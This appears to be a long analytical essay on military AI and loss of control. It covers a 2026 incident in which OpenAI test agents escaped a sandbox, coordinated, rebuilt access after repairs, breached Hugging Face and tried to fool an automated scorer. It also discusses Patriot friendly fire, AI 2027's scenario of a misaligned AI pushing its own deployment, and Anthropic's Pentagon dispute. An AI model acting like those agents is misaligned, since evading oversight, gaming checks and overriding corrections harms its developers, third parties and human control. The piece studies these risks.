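On the sceptical reading, people made ordinary mistakes and then fixed them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, takes roughly this view. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs of trouble. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before the managers handling the problem understood that agents were cooperating.

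OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that misled other agents. It estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software around its public products reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If these estimates are right, fairly ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack.

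The sceptics are right about the management, but they leave out how capable the agents were. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, though probably few were on this scale.

Whether people lost control depends on the definition. The agents acted against what OpenAI wanted, which is enough to meet the Senate bill's definition. The Singapore Consensus definition requires that people have "no clear path to regaining control", and they did have one. On Apollo Research's scale, the incident was probably a "deviation", since people contained the harm fairly easily. It is also unclear whether anyone tried to correct the agents and failed. OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was under way. When Hugging Face cut off access, one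 of the remaining agents decided that the server must be overloaded and waited.

The agents came closest to resisting correction in early July. OpenAI's repairs wiped an older message board and closed one route to wider access, but by 8 July new agents had built another board and found another route. They may not have known that they were undoing a correction, but the result for OpenAI was the same as if they had. People also regained control partly by luck, because the unexplained stoppage on 12 July meant that Hugging Face never had to lock out the whole group at its most active.

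### Military cyber agents

Before the attack, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argued in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that hacking software could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence. They worried about fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a state. In their main example, a government tells an agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent learns that officials print the voter rolls a week before polling day, and it erases the records the day before the printing.

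They think two groups of researchers have neglected this danger. Military ethicists have focused on physical weapons, asking who is responsible for a killing and whether machines make it too tempting to use force. AI safety researchers discuss loss of control, but mostly in the abstract, without explaining how a system with the wrong aims would do large-scale damage.

Dubber and Lazar worry less about physical weapons because these need fuel, ammunition and maintenance, which a drone that escapes control would soon lack. They therefore compare a single rogue platform to an industrial accident. This is a good reason to doubt that a rogue weapon could keep attacking for long, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger of a single strike. Aguirre's container of microdrones would need no resupply to kill 100,000 people, and a nuclear-armed Status-6 needs to reach its target only once. Dubber and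 Lazar answer that physical controls and human overrides can limit the danger from strategic weapons, but this may be harder with a drone that nobody can contact for two and a half days.

Software needs no fuel or ammunition, and it can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar expect states to build agents that attack electricity, fuel and water, and perhaps to have them retaliate automatically if an enemy cuts off the government. As in the competition claim, rivalry would push states to field such agents before testing them fully. Losing control of an agent would be far more serious if it had copies on many networks with redundant connections. It could be very hard to shut down, because disconnecting one machine would leave the others running.

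The July attack strongly supports their view that such agents are feasible. In 2025 they thought AI could already handle almost every stage of a cyberattack but still lacked software that could reliably direct a whole operation in messy real conditions. The OpenAI agents largely managed this, although nobody had assigned them a leader. They divided the work among themselves, and one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

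The attack is weaker evidence about whether a military agent would be hard to shut down. The OpenAI agents ran on OpenAI's computers and sent instructions to Hugging Face's, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. They also used enormous amounts of computing power, which is a kind of supply line. A state's agent that depended on a large model would need a data centre too, unless its designers made the model small enough to run on the machines the agent broke into.

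The agents' work did survive a shutdown. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the internal service. Someone who stops an agent still has to find everything it wrote down, stole or left for others. OpenAI could search its own systems for such material, but a government whose agent had spent months inside another country's power grid could hardly ask the grid's owner to help search.

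A military might also find it hard to adopt the precautions that reassure OpenAI. The company blocks dangerous hacking requests from its customers, while an army's cyber unit would want an agent that accepts them. The unit could still monitor the agent's reasoning and instruct it to stay within its orders. But the agent would have to learn to break into some systems and leave similar ones alone, which is harder than learning never to break in.

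### The agents and the drones compared

OpenAI's agents succeeded at things their owner had not permitted, whereas the drone that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia failed at the task its owners had given it. The agents' instructions stated that only the intended flaw counted. The agents understood this rule and looked for ways to appear to have followed it, so the problem was not simply a badly worded request carried out literally.

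A targeting agent with the habits of the July agents would behave very differently from Maven. Suppose an officer tells it to find a particular enemy commander by morning, but the commander has left the area. A good intelligence analyst would report failure. The agent might instead study what evidence the reviewing officer checks, then identify someone else as the commander and attach that evidence. Nothing suggests that Maven did anything like this at Minab. The July agents put much of their effort into controlling what a reviewer would see, though METR found that they were almost always trying to fool an automated scorer and very rarely people.

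Coordination matters for the same reason. Armed forces may want drones to cooperate, and commanders can decide in advance which drones may direct the others. In July the agents set up their own chain of command, and one agent dropped its doubts after another gave it an order. A soldier would have good reason to ignore an unlawful order from someone outside the chain of command. An agent that could not tell whether an order came from someone with the authority to give it would be a poor safeguard in a weapon, even if its own judgement was sound at first.

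The harm was much smaller and easier to repair. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, though it could not be sure of recovering data that the agents had copied elsewhere. Humanitarian campaigners can fairly point out that the incident closest to what AI safety researchers fear killed nobody, while the officers behind the Minab strike kept formal control throughout.

Their complaint about blame applies here as well. The July attack is easily described as machines escaping, which obscures the fact that OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks, removed some safeguards and restarted the test after a warning. METR's independent inquiry did little to correct this, because its agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning and cooperation but excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the incident. OpenAI examined those itself, and the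 security firm CrowdStrike checked key findings.

### What a ban on weapons would miss

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not have applied to the July attack. The agents fired no weapons, their targets were computers, and the company running them was conducting a test in peacetime. The ICRC describes autonomous weapons as systems that use sensors and target profiles to detect a person or object and apply force to it. Aguirre's proposed treaty excludes cyberweapons entirely.

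A military agent that shut down a city's water supply would be a harder case. A state that wanted to include it might argue that it fits the general definition because it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. States that wanted to exclude it would reply that code is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. Even if the definition did cover the agent, a ban limited to weapons that target people would not apply to it, because its target would be a pump controller, although people might die as a result.

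OpenAI has nevertheless borrowed the campaigners' language. It concludes that AI companies must keep their systems "under meaningful human control", and describes the incident as a "warning shot" about the possibility of loss of control. In Geneva, "meaningful human control" is a standard for each use of force. OpenAI appears to use the same words for a broader demand, that people can supervise and stop its systems.

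The July agents knowingly worked around their instructions, which the drones did not do. The incident therefore provides the shared-failure claim with an example it lacked, but it also shows how little the drones have in common with such agents, since a recognition module that mistakes one vehicle for another has no instruction to work around. The claim would become much stronger if armed forces started running weapons with agents like those of July, because the weapons would then use the same kind of model and have the same trained habits. A treaty that dealt with recognition errors would not address this connection.

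The pathway claim is that danger comes from the authority people give to machines. Hugging Face gave these agents no authority, and OpenAI gave them very little. They are far from superintelligent, yet they obtained access that nobody had granted. Withholding military permissions therefore looks like a weaker protection than it did when only a superintelligence seemed able to get around it. It is still useful, because a system that already holds the launch codes has no need to break in, and getting into a company's servers does not show that the agents could have reached a missile launcher with a separate network and a physical key.

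For cyber agents, Dubber and Lazar recommend keeping the technology from rogue actors, researching ways to disable an agent that has escaped control, and building backup systems that let power and water companies work without computers. They consider military cyber agents inevitable and do not propose banning them. Paper records and a hand-operated generator would help a hospital whether the attacking agent was following its government's orders or had stopped following them.

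## Scenarios in which militaries hand over authority step by step

OpenAI's agents took access that nobody had given them, but in several scenarios about armed forces, officers and ministers hand over authority themselves, for reasons that look sound at each step. These scenarios are probably the strongest theoretical form of the continuum argument, because they require no reckless leader and, until the last step, no machine with aims of its own.

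### How sensible decisions could add up

Suppose 20 missiles will reach a city within a minute, and an officer needs 15 seconds to check each one and approve an interception. The officer can stop only four, so the army lets the officer approve all 20 with one button. This saves many lives, but the officer can no longer tell whether one of the 20 is an airliner. After several years without a mistake, the army shortens the training for the post and moves its best people elsewhere. Then a new minister becomes uneasy and asks to go back to checking each target. Nobody on duty can do that any more, and retraining them would take years, during which a rival might attack, so the minister leaves the system as it is.

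In this scenario, a rival's speed makes waiting for human approval a disadvantage, so approval becomes a formality. The military then loses skills and staff, and withdrawing the system becomes dangerous. The claim that competition leads to loss of control depends mostly on this last step, because a government that can easily take authority back has not lost much by delegating it.

The government in the story depends on its system, which is different from having lost control of it. A city also depends on its power station, but engineers can still adjust, repair or replace the station. Loss of control would also require the system to act against the government's wishes. The story shows why the government might be unable to switch the system off, but gives no reason to expect the system to misbehave.

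The history of military technology makes the early steps believable. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) compares military AI to gunpowder and nuclear arms, and describes AI gaining influence first over weapons and increasingly over command. In 2020 an AI agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. In May 2021 the Israeli military used what the paper calls the first AI-guided drone swarm in combat. These examples are good evidence that machines were overtaking people at particular tasks, but weak evidence for the later steps. Winning a simulated dogfight doesn't show that an air force would let its pilots' skills disappear, or that it could not train new pilots.

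### Why smaller wars might speed this up

Most research on advanced AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask whether researchers should pay more attention to other wars, including civil wars, proxy wars and wars between lesser powers. They note that 61 conflicts involving at least one state were active in 2024, the most since records began in 1946.

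Three of their hypotheses concern loss of control over AI that is misaligned, meaning that its objectives do not reflect what people intended:

- **Hasty deployment.** A government that is losing a war may connect an AI system to its command, logistics or intelligence before anyone has tested it properly. If making AI safe costs speed or performance, war raises the price of waiting.
- **Riskier permissions.** A long war uses up administrators and officers, so a fragile state may let AI do their work. The system then gains information and power. If it can also act without approval, signs that something is wrong may go unnoticed for longer.
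- **Harder detection.** Outsiders may not be able to see what an AI system is doing in a war zone, or to tell its errors from human ones. Even if they could, nobody might have the access or legal authority to shut it down. Several AI systems may also interact in ways that no one could have predicted from testing each of them alone.

Kempkey and colleagues give good objections to each. A failure in battle can be disastrous, so commanders may prefer a slower system that they trust. Making AI safe may reduce its performance only slightly. AI could strengthen a weak state's administration by improving its records and reducing corruption, and satellite images make war zones easier to monitor. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether war would add much to the pressure that competition between AI developers already creates.

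They call this part of their work the "most speculative" and decline to put numbers on it. They assume throughout that lesser powers or armed groups get hold of highly capable AI, but do not forecast when that might happen. Their own example of technology spreading has so far involved the spread of human skill, not AI. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and cartel members reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion later to learn drone warfare.

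The evidence is better for their claim that smaller wars could start bigger ones. They estimate the danger by multiplying four quantities: how often smaller wars occur (R_NGPC), how often great powers join on opposite sides (R_inv), how often this creates pressure to escalate (R_esc), and how often they fail to defuse it (1 − R_de):

R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

The result is the rate at which smaller wars grow into great-power wars, because it includes how often smaller wars occur, though the paper labels it the probability of a great-power war given a smaller one. The last term matters more than the label. If diplomats defuse 99 of every 100 dangerous crises, one becomes a great-power war. If shorter deadlines reduce their success to 98, the number of great-power wars doubles, even though the diplomats succeed almost as often as before.

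Kempkey and colleagues attribute the absence of such wars during the Cold War partly to decisions that took hours and to the distance between patrons and the forces they backed, which let a patron disown what its proxy had done. They expect AI to speed up decisions and make a proxy's actions harder to disown. This gives governments a strong reason to keep slow procedures that look inefficient. But the argument is about people losing control of a conflict, which could happen even if the machines obeyed every order.

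### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The United States Army's Patriot air-defence system went through most of the steps in this scenario long before modern AI. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017), who worked on the system for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist, explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot inherited its automatic mode from Safeguard, which was meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among ordinary aircraft, where it can more easily misidentify a target. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it officially instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

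Patriot crews used the system's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for an operator to approve each shot. The Army took the apparent success as proof that it could trust the system, then assigned less experienced crews to it and trained them less. Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper but could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

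In an earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), he describes developers and users edging into the problem "by degrees". By 2003 Patriot's culture included "trusting the system without question". According to GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing admitted that officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had atrophied.

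In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado, killing two airmen. The system had misidentified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew had less than ten seconds to decide. American investigators blamed a failure in the Tornado's identification equipment and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

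To add a human check before any further launch, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Later in the campaign, radar interference made the system detect a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare, but in automatic mode this caused the system to fire. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The human check failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, that the system would fire once the launchers were ready.

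The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the campaign, then barred them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Commanders thus took back in a few weeks the authority that the Army had been giving the machine for a decade. This contradicts any version of the competition claim in which such transfers are practically irreversible. It also supports Kempkey and colleagues' objection that failure in war can make commanders more cautious. Armed Forces Journal's *Controlling armed robots* predicts that leaders shocked by accidents with armed robots will respond in the same way, imposing rules that take the system out of combat.

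But taking the authority back carried unusually little risk. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles engaged by Patriot and some 41,000 coalition flights, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. No more ballistic missiles came after the Air Force's order. If they had, the batteries would often have had too little time to ask permission. The board noted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic procedure. The case therefore shows what commanders do when the machine is killing their own side and the enemy is barely attacking. It is weak evidence of what a government would do under heavy bombardment, which is the situation the competition claim describes.

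Restoring the crews' skills was much harder than restoring the rules. The Army added checks to the firing procedure and taught crews to question the system's output. Hawley found that mistakes like those of 2003 were still too common in a later test of upgraded software. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority to fire, yet he thought the crews' training was too short, and the Army moved people on before they became proficient. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the rules require. This is good evidence that crews lose skills and are slow to regain them. A government that wanted to take back authority during an attack would be relying on people who had not yet relearned the job.

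The Patriot case fits less well with the idea that nobody was reckless. Scuds made automatic fire hard to refuse in 1991, but no enemy forced the Army to shorten training afterwards or ignore a specialist's warning. Some of the handover came from complacency, which a government can correct without an agreement with its rivals. Restoring human approval would not have ended friendly-fire accidents, though. In March 2026 Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es, whose crews all survived, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that at least one piloted Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible.

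A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover Patriot, which targets aircraft and missiles. Aguirre's proposed treaty generally allows automated missile defences, and with reason. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* points out that automatic modes exist because a salvo can arrive faster than people can respond, and Hawley himself supports them for that purpose. The treaty proposals therefore leave the most room for automation in missile defence, where the need for speed is the strongest argument for it and where the handover is most likely to begin.

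### AI 2027 and a system that could arm itself

The pathway claim depends on a future system that turns against its owners and has access to weapons. The best-known story of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, races China to build AI far more capable than people. In one of the two endings, the race continues and the government deploys the AI throughout the armed forces and among policymakers because it performs superbly on tests, even though it is misaligned.

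The AI then cites the race with China to argue for its own deployment on a still wider scale, which is easy because this is "what the humans wanted to do anyways". It plans and persuades better than any person, its remaining opponents lose their credibility, and the government becomes very unlikely to shut it down. With the government's support, it builds robots very quickly, then kills people with a biological weapon.

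The forecasters drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a scenario, and comments from more than 100 people. They call predicting such events an "impossible task". Exercises can help make each character's choices believable, but they don't show how likely the whole sequence of events is. The scenario is also no more plausible than its assumption that the AI is both misaligned and superhumanly persuasive.

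In this ending, the weapons the armed forces already had do little of the killing. Military deployment matters because it gives the AI influence over the people who could stop it and a national security argument against stopping it. A ban on autonomous weapons would change little, since the AI does most of its damage as an adviser and industrial planner.

Swoboda and colleagues answer the pathway claim by arguing that a highly capable system would not need anyone to hand it weapons. A comparison in Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) illustrates this, though they use it to explain why such a system's actions are hard to predict. An amateur with a clever new chess opening plans to play Magnus Carlsen, long the world's strongest player. We can predict that the amateur will lose without knowing which moves Carlsen will make. Likewise, a government that withholds its missiles from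 a superintelligence blocks one route and leaves all the others open, including those it has not thought of.

I would expect the comparison to break down if Carlsen had to start with only a king and two pawns.

 

Greater skill makes up for a lack of weapons, permissions and access only to a point, so how much of these an AI system starts with should matter unless it is overwhelmingly more capable than the people opposing it. Acquiring them also takes time and leaves traces. In July, agents that gained full control of an OpenAI research cluster set off an alert that an agent with existing permission to run the cluster might never have triggered.

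The extra danger from handing over weapons is roughly the chance that the system turns against its owners, multiplied by how much more harm it could do with the weapons than without them. The chance is close to zero for software that only recognises propane tanks. It may be substantial for a superintelligence, but a superintelligence could do nearly as much harm without the weapons. For systems of middling ability, both the chance and the added harm can be large, so the pathway claim is strongest for them.

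That makes the claim more useful to governments than AI 2027 suggests, because systems of middling ability will exist before superintelligence, if superintelligence arrives at all. It also means the most valuable precautions may have little to do with weapons. Kempkey and colleagues list power, information and freedom from approval among the things a misaligned system gains from risky permissions. An AI that reads every internal message and writes the summaries ministers rely on would have plenty of the last two before anyone connected it to a launcher.

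### Machines that obey too few people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over work that used to require them. This could happen without hostile AI or any single transformative advance. Chin and colleagues quote the paper's description of the result, in which people are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

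The argument about states is the most relevant to weapons. Governments have had to take some account of their people because they needed their taxes, work and military service. A government that gets its revenue from automated companies and its security from machines needs much less from its people, so it has less reason to keep them content. A ruler with an army of obedient machines would not face the danger that Nicolae Ceaușescu did in December 1989, when the Romanian army changed sides and he fled the same day.

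Kulveit and colleagues present this scenario as an extension of current trends, which makes it hard to refute and hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of their paper and a similar one, notes that gradual scenarios explicitly or implicitly assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The Patriot case suggests another doubt, because an accident can interrupt the handover even when the technology keeps improving. But the shootdowns killed allied airmen and embarrassed commanders at once, while citizens who slowly lose their bargaining power may never experience a comparable event that alerts everyone to the loss.

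In Kulveit and colleagues' account, nobody has to plan the outcome. A small group could also bring it about deliberately by using obedient machines to seize power. Grey and Segerie separate misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, from misalignment and from the gradual effects of AI on whole societies, such as the concentration of power. They caution that real cases will often combine these. The simplest way to tell a coup from an AI takeover is to ask whether the machines would stop if the commander ordered them to, as they would in a coup.

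By the usual definition in AI safety, this is not loss of control, because the plotters still control the AI. But the rest of the population has lost control of its government, and the loss could be permanent if the regime no longer needs anyone who might overthrow it. Grey and Segerie count both extinction and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as existential risks. So a person can take existential risk from military AI seriously while doubting that machines will ever disobey.

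Making machines reliably obedient would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, but it would also give plotters a force that would carry out any order. This is Aguirre's dilemma about illegal orders on a larger scale. Requiring several people from different institutions to authorise each use would help against both dangers, as long as their approval had not become a formality.

Humanitarian campaigners may find the coup easier to discuss than a rogue superintelligence, because people give the orders and can be held responsible for them. Of the scenarios here, it is also the one in which a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would matter most, because machines for controlling a crowd or hunting down opponents have to target people, as the drones in *Slaughterbots* did. A group already seizing power would ignore the ban, so the ban would have to work earlier, by keeping such weapons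 out of the arsenals that the group would take over.

A ban agreed through the CCW might not forbid governments from using autonomous weapons against their own demonstrators, because the convention covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. Campaigners who want protection against coups backed by such weapons would need a treaty that also governs policing.

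## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

Nobody in those scenarios refuses to supply the machines, but in February 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Both uses would help a government depend less on its own people. The Trump administration punished the company, and two federal courts have since disagreed about whether it was allowed to. The dispute also led many people to explain publicly why a machine should not choose whom to kill, and some of their reasons will hold up longer than others.

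### The contract and the ultimatum

The fullest public account is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

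These limits were written terms that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and once the Pentagon had a model, Anthropic could not block a forbidden use or shut the model down.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Six days earlier, American forces had captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* cites press reports that the forces used Claude in the raid through Palantir, and that the Pentagon was alarmed when an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about it. Anthropic denies that the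 question signalled disapproval.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government and its contractors, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

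On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

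OpenAI had announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of the deadline. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says OpenAI accepted "any lawful use". But according to OpenAI's July 2026 principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes automated decisions and directing autonomous weapons.

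Both accounts could be true if the contract permits any lawful use and then lists exceptions, but that is roughly what Anthropic had offered. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the limits alone do not explain why the Pentagon blacklisted one company and hired the other. The wording may matter, though. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the protections in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) and said it did not reflect his considered views.

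### The Pentagon's reasons

Trump wrote that he would never let a company "dictate how our great military fights and wins wars". Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Michael gave the formal reasons in a four-page memo of 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and again when it sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later said the second complaint referred to a December meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them for permission to make an exception to a red line.

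The government's sabotage argument did not survive the lawsuit, because the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could access a deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black box. The remaining argument was about who decides, and the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, put it best. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the institute argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or restrict essential technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

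One serious concern is that a company that refuses to support autonomous weapons could later refuse to support a war it dislikes, and voters cannot remove its chief executive. But this is a better reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company than to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic at all. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

The Pentagon hasn't softened its position since. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes a 20 November interview in which Michael said that Anthropic's terms rule out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. That is a much longer list than the two uses in the court record.

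### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August the California court ruled for the company. The law at issue there concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and Judge Lin found no reasonable basis to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism.

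On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate the software, which the majority took to include a supplier with no malicious intent. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, causing deaths. They cited a time when Claude had refused to answer researchers at a government agency. Judge Lin had considered what appears to be the same episode and found it harmless, because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

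The courts also disagreed about motive. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority in Washington saw the exclusion as a response to a refused contract term, not to Anthropic's advocacy. The evidence partly supports both readings, since the refusal and the public criticism happened together.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force.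 Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude in its classified work.

Neither court ruled on whether the armed forces may use AI to run autonomous weapons. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. Even if Anthropic wins on every claim, the Pentagon can still buy a model for that purpose from a company willing to sell one.

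### Reliability and principle

Amodei gave different reasons for his two refusals. He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values" even where it is legal. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life.

He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough". He wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon to make AI reliable enough for them. He added that they would need oversight and guardrails "which don't exist today".

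A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum found it strange that Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons meant "not wrong but early", while its other red line was a moral conviction. The commenter concluded that Anthropic would be happy to power these weapons once they were reliable, and worried that some of its employees and supporters had not noticed. "Happy" is a slight overstatement, because Amodei also asked for oversight, but engineers and officials could one day meet all his conditions.

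Suppose that soldiers at a checkpoint wrongly fire on one car in every 1,000, and a machine wrongly fires on five. Over 100,000 cars, the soldiers make 100 mistakes and the machine makes 500, so someone who objects to the machine only because it is less reliable will keep the soldiers. If the machine's rate falls to one in 5,000 a few years later, it will make 20 mistakes, and the same person will have reason to prefer the machine.

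Someone who thinks a machine must never decide who dies will keep the soldiers in both cases. In the second case, that leads to 80 more wrongful shootings, and they owe those victims an explanation. The best reply is probably that a soldier who shoots recklessly can stand trial, while a machine cannot. But some people will think that the possibility of a trial does not justify losing 80 lives.

On the day of the deadline, Max Tegmark gave several reasons for opposing fully autonomous weapons, not all of which depend on their error rate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), he calls these weapons and mass surveillance "affronts to our dignity and liberty". He also objects that current AI is unreliable, calling it "inherently unpredictable and fundamentally brittle". He then argues that autonomous weapons would fuel escalation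 and spread to terrorists "even if they could be made effective". This last concern grows as the weapons improve, because more accurate drones would also help assassins.

Human Rights Watch described Anthropic's limits as "ethical red lines", which fits the refusal on surveillance better than the one on weapons. Most of the reasons in its statement are less permanent than that phrase suggests, because better systems could weaken them. It argues that machines would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, would miss subtle signs of what people intend, and would carry biases against women, people of color and people with disabilities. Better systems would do less to weaken its objection about responsibility. Human Rights Watch attributes the difficulty of holding anyone accountable to the systems' opacity and unpredictability, but even a well-understood machine would sometimes kill the wrong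 person without anyone having committed a crime.

Those who sided with Anthropic agreed on what to refuse in 2026 but not later. A government persuaded only by Amodei's argument might accept a moratorium until the weapons pass a test, but would have no reason to accept a permanent ban.

Support for Anthropic in court is even weaker evidence of agreement about weapons. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta argued that the company's position strengthens America's lead in AI, while Catholic theologians argued that it conforms with Church teaching. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* also lists civil liberties groups, trade associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Many of them could support Anthropic because they object to the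 government punishing a company for its views, whatever they think of autonomous weapons.

### What a company's refusal can't do

Tegmark asked for legislation because he did not want people's safety to depend on "a company's internal policy", and the dispute supports his view. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and he had a new agreement within days. The competition claim therefore applies to companies too, since one supplier's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract. OpenAI's published limits suggest that Anthropic's refusal may have had some effect, but nobody has shown that the refusal led OpenAI to adopt them.

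A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have mattered more here than in the earlier cases. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", and if the United States had joined such a ban, that term would have excluded the weapons that humanitarian campaigners worry about most. Anthropic would not have needed its own clause against them, though the disagreement over surveillance would have remained.

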